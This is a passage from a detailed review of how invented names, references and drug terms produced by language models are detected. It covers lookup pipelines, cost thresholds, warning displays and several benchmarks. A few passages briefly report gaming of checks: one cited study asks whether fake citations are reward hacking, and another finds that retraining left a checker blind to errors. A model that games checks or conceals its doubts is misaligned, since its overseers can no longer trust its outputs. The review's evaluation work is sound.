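Looking up those 1,120 names keeps the flag on 98% of the invented names and clears 95% of the real ones. About 137 invented names and 49 real ones remain flagged, for a precision of 74% and a recall of 69%. Looking up all 10,000 names without the probe raises recall to 98% but lowers precision to 29%, and takes about nine times as many lookups. The table also shows the results if only 0.2% of the names are invented.

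| Invented | Method | Lookups | Invented names flagged | Real names flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Probe alone | 0 | 140 | 980 | 12.5% | 70% |
| 2% | Probe, then lookup | 1,120 | 137 | 49 | 74% | 69% |
| 2% | Lookup alone | 10,000 | 196 | 490 | 29% | 98% |
| 0.2% | Probe alone | 0 | 14 | 998 | 1.4% | 70% |
| 0.2% | Probe, then lookup | 1,012 | 14 | 50 | 22% | 69% |
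| 0.2% | Lookup alone | 10,000 | 20 | 499 | 4% | 98% |

Automated lookups usually take little effort, so most of the work is reviewing flagged names by hand. If each name takes five minutes, reviewing the flags at the 2% rate takes about 16 hours with the probe and 57 without it. Dropping the probe catches 59 more invented names but adds 441 false alarms, or 7.5 per extra name caught. At the 0.2% rate, dropping it catches only six more and adds 449 false alarms, or about 76 per extra name caught.

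Both rates are plausible for references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a test of programs that check references, use 2% as a realistic rate for conference papers but stress that this is an estimate. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a rate of 0.14% in 50 survey papers about language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise language model in HALLMARK, would have a precision of 16% at a rate of 2% and only about 1% at a rate of 0.14%.

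Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used one program to detect economic announcements from jumps in share-index futures on three sets of dates. Real announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates, and 0%, 9% and 82% of the program's detections were false. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better between collections, but recall still ranged from about 66% to 90% in this study.

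### When two checks fail on the same names

The worked example multiplies the error rates of the probe and the lookup, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Rare real names break this assumption. The probe tends to flag them because they are unfamiliar to the model, and registers are more likely to lack them.

In the 2% example, the register lacks 490 of the 9,800 real names. Suppose these are mostly rare names and the probe flags half of them, while its overall false positive rate stays at 10%. Then 245 real names remain flagged instead of 49, and precision falls from 74% to 36%.

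A real paper can fail both a language model's check and a database lookup because it is new. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without search tools, it wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 76% of those from 2024–2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 12% and 7% of the 2024–2025 papers, though they may have seen records of those papers in training. New preprints can also take weeks or months to reach Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, so a database lookup may miss them too.

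Repeating one checker doesn't provide independent evidence either. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited the items an automated verifier flagged in four arms of an experiment. Of the 55 items flagged in all four arms, 31 were true hallucinations and 18 were errors by the verifier. Agreement across arms still helped, since only 13 of the 50 items flagged in a single arm were true hallucinations.

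Different checks can also miss the same invented names. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that all the detectors it tested got worse as the names in a question and its answer became more strongly associated. For the strongest associations, most of the detectors did barely better than chance.

Misses of this kind don't show up in a system's own statistics. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one model solve maths problems and another check the solutions, and repeatedly retrained the first model on the corrections. Based on the checker's verdicts, about 3% of the delivered answers appeared to be wrong, but the true figure was between 14% and 32%. Even without retraining, the true figure was about 13%.

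The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged names by a separate method. In the 2% example, the probe and lookup leave 9,814 names unflagged, 63 of them invented. A sample of 300 would contain about two of the invented ones. Finding two would show that the system misses some, but two is too few to measure recall accurately.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Let p be the probability that a name is invented, M the cost of missing an invented name and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the name unflagged costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

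p > F / (F + M)

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970, and argues that a system's threshold should be adjustable as the stakes change. The rule needs a realistic probability for the text being checked. In the 2% example, a name the probe flags has only a 12.5% chance of being invented, whatever score the probe gave it.

The next table applies the rule to the worked example, ignoring the cost of the lookups. The cost ratios are assumptions that each user should replace with their own.

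| Setting | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold for p | Best method at 2% | Best method at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug recommendation | 500 | 0.2% | Look up every name | Look up every name |
| Literature review | 20 | 5% | Look up every name | Probe, then lookup |
| Live chat | 1 | 50% | Probe, then lookup | No warning without further evidence |

An invented drug name in a recommendation could harm a patient, while a false alarm takes a pharmacist a few minutes to check. A recommendation also contains few names, so there is little reason to limit lookups. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), on a system for drug-safety reports, treats invented drug names as "never events", errors that must not happen. It applies strict checks to drug names but leaves misspellings unsolved. A flag shouldn't change a prescription by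 itself. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends sending every alert to a clinician and never changing medication automatically.

In a literature review, an invented reference is embarrassing and can mislead readers, but the reviewer should open every important paper anyway. The difficult decision is how many false alarms to accept in order to catch the last few inventions. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports results for a similar task, detecting hallucinations in 1,161 real peer reviews, 20 of which contained one. A specially trained model found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 with about three false alarms. Finding the last three therefore added about 83 false alarms for each one. That is too many if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but acceptable if it is 500 times as bad.

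In a live chat about films or football, a wrong warning can be as annoying as a wrong name. Stopping answers with high probe scores would lose too many correct ones, so a high score should trigger a lookup that the user doesn't see. The system should show a warning only if the lookup fails. If the user asks which drug to take, the system should switch to the threshold for drug recommendations.

### Pipelines with measured results

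Most of the tested systems check references. Their results depend heavily on how they combine the databases. Kim and colleagues searched for the titles of 1,119 real and faulty references in Crossref, OpenAlex and a preprint archive, then applied three rules to the same search results:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if at least two lack it | 42% | 20% |
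| Flag if all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

The strictest rule has low recall because many faulty references combine a real title with incorrect details. The team's own program, bibtex-updater, also flags contradictions between a reference and its record. This raises recall to 82% with a false positive rate of 5%.

The team then added a second stage. The first stage settled 882 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five searches for each. With every reference still unresolved counted as flagged, the two stages together had a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. If 2% of references are faulty, that implies a precision of about 35%. Kim and colleagues treat this performance as an upper limit, because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test.

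The second stage contributed less than it seems from these figures. Claude cleared only 2 of the 237 references, so flagging all of them would have given almost the same result. More than half of the test references were faulty, as were nearly all of those that the first stage couldn't resolve. Both proportions would be much lower in ordinary reference lists.

İlter ran a similar sequence on the 9,281 references in the 50 survey papers. Automated lookups verified 8,645. After setting aside web pages, software and real works with a wrong identifier, İlter searched again for the doubtful references and judged 326 by hand. Only 13 of those were fabricated, about one in 25. Most of the rest were real publications, and many others were blog posts, reports or theses.

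The first lookups classed 49 references as missing or as having another work's identifier. Reviewing only those would have caught just 5 of the 13 fabrications. The other eight looked enough like real papers to count as partial matches. İlter had help from Claude but no second human reviewer, which makes the count of 13 less certain.

An earlier version of the same audit flagged 939 citations, none of which was fabricated. The program read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces corrupted titles and identifiers. It also extracted no references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. The new version reads the papers' source files and never counts a failed lookup as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

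A second search can correct many first-stage errors. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels that Chen and colleagues had produced with OpenAlex and web search, and agreed with 93% of them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), database lookups alone matched human labels on only 46% of a sample, so a model with web search re-examined the 31,980 citations that the lookups had marked as fabricated or unverifiable. The model skipped the citations that the lookups had marked as real, a shortcut that the paper acknowledges failed on its data.

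Two thresholds help decide which references need human review. The system in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labels a reference as existing if its match score is at least 0.85, fabricated if the score is below 0.60, and unresolved in between. In a sample of 100, people agreed with 97% of the "existing" labels and 88% of the "fabricated" ones, but only 43% of the "unresolved" ones, so human review is most useful for the unresolved references.

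There is much less evidence on clinical text. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviews 21 sources, of which only five were empirical. One of the five tested a urology system that retrieves documents before it answers. The system gave better responses than the model alone in 88.5% of cases. None of the five appears to have tested a full sequence of retrieval, lookup and human review.

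### What to do with a flagged name

If a name is still missing after a second search and could affect a patient's treatment, a person should decide. The same goes for a reference in somebody else's paper, because flagging it amounts to accusing the author.

If the text must be released before anyone can check it, the reader needs a warning next to the doubtful name, with a link to the sources searched. Removing the name is safe only if the evidence against it is conclusive and the sentence still makes sense without it. For example, deleting an invented reference leaves a claim without support, so the claim needs a new source or must be deleted too.

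A warning works only if people act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people use AI answers. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Source links and descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. Few of the studies directly measured whether people checked anything.

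Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured how showing a model's uncertainty affects whether people check its answers. They gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and recorded whether they clicked the links provided or searched the web. Showing the model's uncertainty for each reasoning step made people check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched on 25% instead of 34%. Highlighting uncertain words didn't significantly change how often people checked, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. The uncertainty scores came from the model itself, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a failed lookup.

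Highlighting did help in a smaller study by Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, in which 12 people answered questions about AI text based on supplied documents. Marking suspect passages improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, although people ranked the more detailed displays as more useful. Incorrect marks were associated with lower accuracy, so false alarms may cause errors as well as waste readers' time.

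*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing search results next to an answer also helped people detect hallucinations. But they then rated the AI system lower, which gives a company that relies on user ratings a reason to leave the results out.

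## Testing models with terms and names that do not exist

The checks so far start with text that a model has already written. Researchers can also test a model directly by asking it about something they have invented. If the model describes it as real, the answer is wrong whatever the details, so nobody has to write an answer key or look up each reply. The test measures the model's acceptance rate, which is the share of invented items it describes as real.

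The test works only if the names really are invented and someone can reliably tell which answers accept them as real.

### How PhantomBench builds its names

Some tests cover only drugs, diseases or species. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) covers many more fields with 62,411 invented items. Of these, 36,901 are medical, scientific or legal terms, and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places.

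To make a term, a program splits real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the pieces. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". The program then replaces half the words in a real term, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". The replacement can also be an unaltered real word, as in "levamisole dermatitis".

Names of events and works often combine a stock phrase with a distinctive word, so they need a different method. The program collects frequent phrases, such as "Battle for", and adds rarer words from the same category to make names such as "Battle for Wagner".

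This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, books and academic papers. They discarded the 31,001 candidates (28%) that appeared at least once. More than 5,500 of those appeared over 1,000 times, so recombining real words often produces a real term. They then removed some of the names of events and works so that no stock phrase occurred more than 20 times.

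### Are the names really invented?

The surviving names don't appear in Dolma, but that doesn't prove they don't exist, and Dolma contains nothing written after 2023. Jung and Gonen therefore ran two further checks on a sample of 2,260 items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web for each item and flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. Gemini also suggested synonyms for the items, and 156 items (6.9%) had at least one synonym in Dolma. "Vibratory coefficients", for example, is close to "vibration coefficients". Some of the suggestions weren't true synonyms, so 6.9% is probably too high.

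Removing either group changed no model's failure rate on any type of question by more than 1.7 percentage points. Even if the groups don't overlap, at most about 11.5% of the sample is doubtful.

Neither check deals with terms that have never been used but can still be interpreted. A substantive answer about such a term isn't necessarily a fabrication. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so explaining "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole is a reasonable interpretation. The test counts this as an error unless the model makes clear that it is guessing. "Ava Tropical depression" has a similar problem, because a real Cyclone Ava hit Madagascar in 2018.

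The names also need to be plausible. Two people rated 50 invented terms and 10 rare real ones, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is weak evidence that the invented terms were plausible, because the sample was small and the raters hardly agreed about which terms looked well formed. They also rated the invented names of events and works as less specific than real ones, with an average of 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6.

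### Deciding what counts as abstention

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the answers. It counted a response as abstention if the model said it didn't know, questioned the name, asked for more context or openly answered a different question. To test the judge, four people, including one of the authors, labelled 120 responses. Gemini's labels were good enough to replace those of any one annotator, according to a statistical test designed for this purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so it graded some of its own answers.

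Answers that silently substitute a real term for the invented one are harder to classify. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins, without mentioning the change. A drug search that turns "dimicillin" into ampicillin has the same fault. In 327 of the answers judged to be failures, the model had used a very similar term that does appear in Dolma. Not counting any of these as failures would lower the average failure rate by only 0.45 points. Jung and Gonen couldn't reliably count substitutions that changed the name more.

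### Asking whether a thing exists, and asking what it means

Six small open models answered questions about all 62,411 items. On average, they wrongly accepted an item as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. Gemma 3 12B failed on 73% of all questions, while Llama 3.1 8B failed on only 7%. Without Gemma 3, the averages would be about 10% and 23%.

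The gap is wider for some newer models. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of invented terms when asked whether they exist but gave a meaning for 41.6%. These are the acceptance rates for a subset of 1,060 terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
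| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to invent information when a question assumes that something exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because questions about dates also assume existence, yet most of these models handled them much better than questions about meanings. They suggest that open questions have a wider range of plausible answers. The words in a term can also suggest a meaning, as in "levamisole dermatitis", but they seldom suggest a date.

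If you doubt a name in a model's answer, it makes sense to ask in a new conversation whether the thing exists before asking about its details, but the reply is weaker evidence than a lookup.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did better only up to a point. In the Qwen 3 family, the average acceptance rate for invented names of events and works fell from 27% in the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 10% in the 14-billion model, then rose back to 27% in the 32-billion model. Llama 3.3 70B also did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, but because they are different versions, training may explain the difference better than size.

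Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, recognised nonexistent terms well but did poorly on the other questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B gave meanings for 67% of the invented terms. The test didn't include the same model before its reasoning training, so other differences could explain the result.

The results don't show whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. On questions about where a term came from, its rate improved from 73% at low reasoning effort to 44% at medium effort. But the 44% covers only the answers it finished within the length limit, which were 25% of its answers at medium effort. If it had finished them all, the rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 86%.

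Training on medical or legal text had mixed effects:

| General model | Specialised version | Field | Acceptance rate, general | Acceptance rate, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Medicine | 90% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | BioMistral 7B | Medicine | 67% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | SaulLM 7B | Law | 64% | 90% |

The results show that specialist training doesn't reliably teach a model which terms in its field are real. But all of these models are small, so the results are a poor guide to the large models that hospitals and law firms might use today.

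### False statements in answers that abstain

An answer can reject an invented name and still be wrong about something else. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known incident, but then described a fabricated collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017.

Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers and found 23 with specific claims about related things. Web searches showed that 11 of those 23 answers, or 17% of the 64, contained something false or non-existent. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 28%. The acceptance rate doesn't count any of these errors, and a system that stops checking once a model has declined to answer would miss them too.

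### HalluLens and earlier tests

Jung and Gonen cite several earlier tests with artificial concepts, including ALCUNA (2023) and HypoTermQA (2024). They argue that most of these tests cover few fields or use names that a language model made up. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used both model-made and recombined names, so its results show how much the choice between them can matter.

One part of HalluLens has 8,000 recombined names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". The researchers checked these only against the databases that supplied the parts, which is a weaker test than searching billions of documents. The other part has 1,950 invented businesses, events and products. Two models generated names and a third combined them, because models often recognise names they generated themselves. The researchers then discarded any names that a web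 search found.

All 13 models accepted a higher share of the recombined names than of the model-made ones. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the model-made ones, and Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% and 10%. One passage in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but the paper's table clearly shows this one. The two sets of names also cover different subjects, so the way the names were made may not be the only cause of the difference. Whatever the cause, acceptance rates from tests with different kinds of names aren't comparable.

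PhantomBench gives some evidence that models are more likely to accept an invented item if it is plausible. Acceptance correlated weakly (about 0.2 in each case) with how closely the item resembled the real one it came from and with the probability a language model gave its wording.

HalluLens can also generate new names for each test. This is useful because a published list of invented names may end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn to recognise them without getting better at recognising other invented names.

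### Abstaining on real names

A model that declined every question would have an acceptance rate of zero and be useless. You therefore need to measure how often it abstains on real things too. Abstention then works like any other check on names. Its recall is the share of invented names on which the model abstains, and its false positive rate is the share of real ones. A simple measure of selectivity is

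selectivity = abstention on invented names − abstention on real ones

A perfect model would score 100 points, and one that abstained at random would score 0. Bang and colleagues don't calculate this, but they also gave their models short questions about facts in Wikipedia, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Abstains on invented names | Abstains on Wikipedia questions | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
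| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the second-lowest acceptance rate for invented names among the 13 models, but it abstained almost as often on questions that have answers. GPT-4o accepted about three times as many invented names but was far more selective about when it abstained. The Gemma models declined every question about an invented medicine, but only because they declined to give information about any medicine.

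The comparison is unfair to cautious models, because the Wikipedia questions ask for obscure details, such as a film's rank in a critics' survey. A model may know the film exists but not know its rank. Jung and Gonen made a better-matched comparison by asking the same types of question about invented items and about real ones that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained much more often on the invented items. But the three with the lowest acceptance rates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the real ones.

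Some of those abstentions are correct. If you ask where a general scientific concept "took place", a good answer is that the question doesn't apply. This kind of reply was much more common for well-known things than for invented ones, so a high abstention rate on real names doesn't always mean the model is too cautious.

### Invented names as stand-ins for rare ones

Testing models on rare real terms is hard because somebody has to find the right answers. Jung and Gonen argue that invented terms can be used instead. They compared how often models abstained on invented items and on real items that appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item, the correlation between the two abstention rates was 0.777. The correlation between invented and common items was 0.306.

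The models also abstained in similar ways. The researchers sorted abstaining answers into five types, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error. They then calculated

distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the shares of each type for two groups of items. The distance is the share of answers you would have to move to another type to make the groups match. Its median across eight models was 0.09 between invented and rare items, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

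This is good evidence that how often a model abstains on invented terms predicts how often it abstains on rare ones. It doesn't show how often the model is right about rare terms, because the study compared abstentions and didn't check the answers. A high correlation also doesn't mean the two abstention rates are equal.

If models respond to rare and invented terms in much the same way, training them to decline questions about invented terms will probably make them decline questions about rare real ones more often. Probes also have difficulty distinguishing rare real terms from invented ones.

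### Does web search solve the problem?

Chatbots can now search the web for a term, find nothing and say so. Jung and Gonen agree that search often helps current versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to abstain, but they say that a model may still invent details when a rare term returns a few pages, and that search may work less well in languages other than English. Some organisations, for example in health care or national security, also can't let a model search the web because of privacy, safety or cost. Jung and Gonen also see a deeper flaw in a model that can't recognise the limits of its own knowledge.

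They didn't measure acceptance rates with search, but one of their checks allows a rough comparison. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 7% of the 2,260 sampled items when asked whether they exist. With search, it flagged 4.6% as existing, and some of those may be real. The two sets of questions may have differed in wording, and the comparison doesn't cover the harder question of what a term means.

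The privacy argument seems the strongest, because it applies however good search becomes. Search can also do harm if somebody has published the invented name, as happened with bixonimania. PhantomBench can't detect that problem, because it excludes any name that appears in Dolma.

### The newest models

PhantomBench's results don't include Claude or OpenAI's closed models. The nearest recent evidence for those models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its questions are about real facts, so it measures how readily a model guesses but doesn't show whether the model would accept an invented name. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

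Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models guessed much less often. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on Gemini 4 Carbon's October launch, gives 11% for that model and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. At medium effort, Carbon's rate is also 4%.

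In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this may not be a real deterioration, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

The hallucination rate depends only on the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines to answer most of the questions, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

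## How models respond to invented drugs, diseases and species

Researchers have put invented names in clinical cases, medication lists, and questions about drugs and microbes. The rates at which models accepted these names range from 0.5% to 92%, partly because the models differ and partly because the researchers asked about the names in very different ways.

### False details in clinical cases

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 simulated clinical cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". An answer failed if it elaborated on the invented detail.

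Six models gave 5,400 answers under three conditions: with normal settings, with a warning in the prompt meant to reduce hallucinations, and at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words. Without the warning, the models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and settings. The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%.

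Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. If a model's most likely answer accepts the false detail, removing the randomness won't help. Short versions of the cases led to slightly more errors than long versions with the same medical content.

Every case contained an invented detail, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also makes models doubt real but rare tests.

The same group later tested GPT-5 and found that it adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). A single warning prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, apparently much lower than GPT-4o's rate with a warning. It seems GPT-5 could usually recognise the detail as doubtful but didn't mention this unless the prompt encouraged it to. The group doesn't appear to have published a retest on models released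 in 2026.

The group's next study tested false advice instead of invented names. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* says the researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, models accepted false information in about 32% of all cases and almost 47% of those with discharge notes. That article reports 20 models, while Mount Sinai mentions nine. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* adds that appeals to authority made models more likely to accept false claims, although most other kinds of faulty argument made them less likely to. The rates suggest that models are more likely to accept false information when it appears in an official-looking document,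 but they don't measure acceptance of invented names.

### Drug names with a familiar ending

Mo and colleagues, whose invented drugs include "dimicillin", tested whether an ending that marks a drug's class is enough to make a model treat an invented drug as real. They started from 653 real drugs on an American Medical Association list of name parts and made two invented names to match each one:

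| Condition | How the name is made | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real drug | Real stem, real ending | ampicillin |
| Fake drug | Meaningless stem, real ending | dimicillin |
| Nonsense word | The same meaningless stem, meaningless ending | dimiglimto |

Because the fake drug and the nonsense word share a stem, any difference between their results should come from the ending. The researchers searched Google for each fake drug and found none listed as a medication in the first ten results.

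Ten models then did two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the question was "What is dimicillin?", and the options were the definition that fits the name's ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open task, the question was whether the drug was effective for a particular condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each open answer treated the drug as real, and agreed with human labels on 92.3% of 300 answers.

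Models accepted the fake drugs more readily than the nonsense words in both tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the name's ending had a stronger effect on larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and two Gemini models, than on models with seven billion parameters. Larger models have probably learned the endings better. In the open task, two medical models, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, often treated all three kinds of name as real medications.

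The paper's detailed breakdown covers three of the smaller models. These overall rates are calculated from it:

| Model | Right definition for a real drug | Definition that fits a fake drug's ending | Treats a real drug as real | Treats a fake drug as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3 7B | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

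Meditron3 is a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra medical training. In the open task, it recognised real drugs more often than Qwen did, by 12 percentage points, but it also accepted fake ones more often, by 35 points. The extra training seems to have made it treat any name in a medical question as a drug.

Models often described even "tablecillin", an everyday word with a drug ending, as a plausible medication. Asking for a rationale before the answer made models more cautious overall, so they rejected more fake drugs but also a few more real ones. A warning like the one in the clinical cases could have the same side effect.

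### Borrowed facts and missing doubts

Mo and colleagues sampled 70 answers that treated a fake drug as real. Two people, one with medical training, tried to trace each claim in these answers to a real drug.

| Claims in the answer | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All traceable to real drugs | 22 | 31.4% |
| Some traceable, some fabricated | 33 | 47.1% |
| None traceable | 15 | 21.4% |

In 55 of the 70 answers (78.6%), the model used facts about real drugs. Often it treated the fake name as a brand name or alias of a real drug and then described that drug. Such answers are hard to catch by checking their medical claims, many of which are true of the real drug, so looking up the name is more reliable.

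The models usually expressed no doubt when they accepted a fake drug in the open task. Gemini 3 Flash used uncertain language in only 1.8% of these answers, compared with 27.1% for OLMo 3 7B and 33.6% for Meditron3.

The models' explanations don't reliably reveal the shortcut either. The researchers picked 70 drugs for which the ending seemed to determine the answer, replaced the rest of each name with a meaningless string, and asked the models to explain their choices. Meditron3 chose the definition that fits the ending 42 times but mentioned the ending in only two of those explanations. Qwen chose it 41 times and mentioned the ending in eight. A model's confident explanation of what a drug does is therefore poor evidence that it has learned anything about that drug.

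### Measuring reliance on the ending

A model may also rely on the ending when the drug is real. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer for four versions of a name: the real name, the real ending with a meaningless stem, the real stem with a meaningless ending, and a name with neither. Call these probabilities R, E, S and N. The three scores are

affix score = (E − N) / (R − N)

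stem score = (S − N) / (R − N)

holistic score = (R − E − S + N) / (R − N)

The difference R − N is the total effect of using the real name instead of nonsense. The affix score is the share of this effect that the ending produces alone, and the stem score is the share the stem produces alone. The holistic score is the share that appears only when the two are together, which suggests that the model has learned about that particular drug.

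Suppose that R is 0.90, E is 0.70, S is 0.20 and N is 0.10. The total effect is 0.80, so the scores are

affix score = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

stem score = 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125

holistic score = (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125

Three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of this drug comes from the ending of its name. The scores add up to 1, but one can be above 1 if another is negative. For antazoline, an antihistamine used for allergies, OLMo's affix score was 2.27 and its holistic score was −1.52. The real name did worse than invented names with the same ending. OLMo confused antazoline with naphazoline, a decongestant.

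The published scores are averages over ten sets of invented stems and endings. A drug counts as affix-dependent if its affix score is at least 0.1 higher than its other two scores. If the total effect isn't reliably above 0.1, the drug goes into a "no signal" group.

*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, summarises the results for OLMo. Depending on the task, 12–18% of the real drugs were affix-dependent, and 51–59% gave no signal. Ai2 interprets the drugs that gave no signal as ones the model doesn't really know. That is reasonable for OLMo, but drugs also give no signal when a model accepts every name. In the open task, 474 of the 653 drugs gave no signal with Meditron3, although it treated 83% of them as real.

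Ai2 also reports that OLMo relied more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rare in its training text. The paper's results support this for the multiple-choice task, where the correlation between frequency and affix score was −0.21, but not for the open task, where it was −0.06 and not significant. Calculating the scores requires access to a model's probabilities, so it can't be done for many of the leading commercial models.

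The researchers traced the shortcut inside OLMo to its early and middle layers and found a single direction in the activations that controlled it. Shifting the activations one way made OLMo reject 84% of the fake drugs it had strongly favoured defining, and shifting them the other way made it define 76% of those it had strongly favoured rejecting. This direction resembles the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found for people and films. It might help a probe detect when a model is guessing from a drug's ending, but the researchers didn't test a detector.

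### Pokémon names in medication lists

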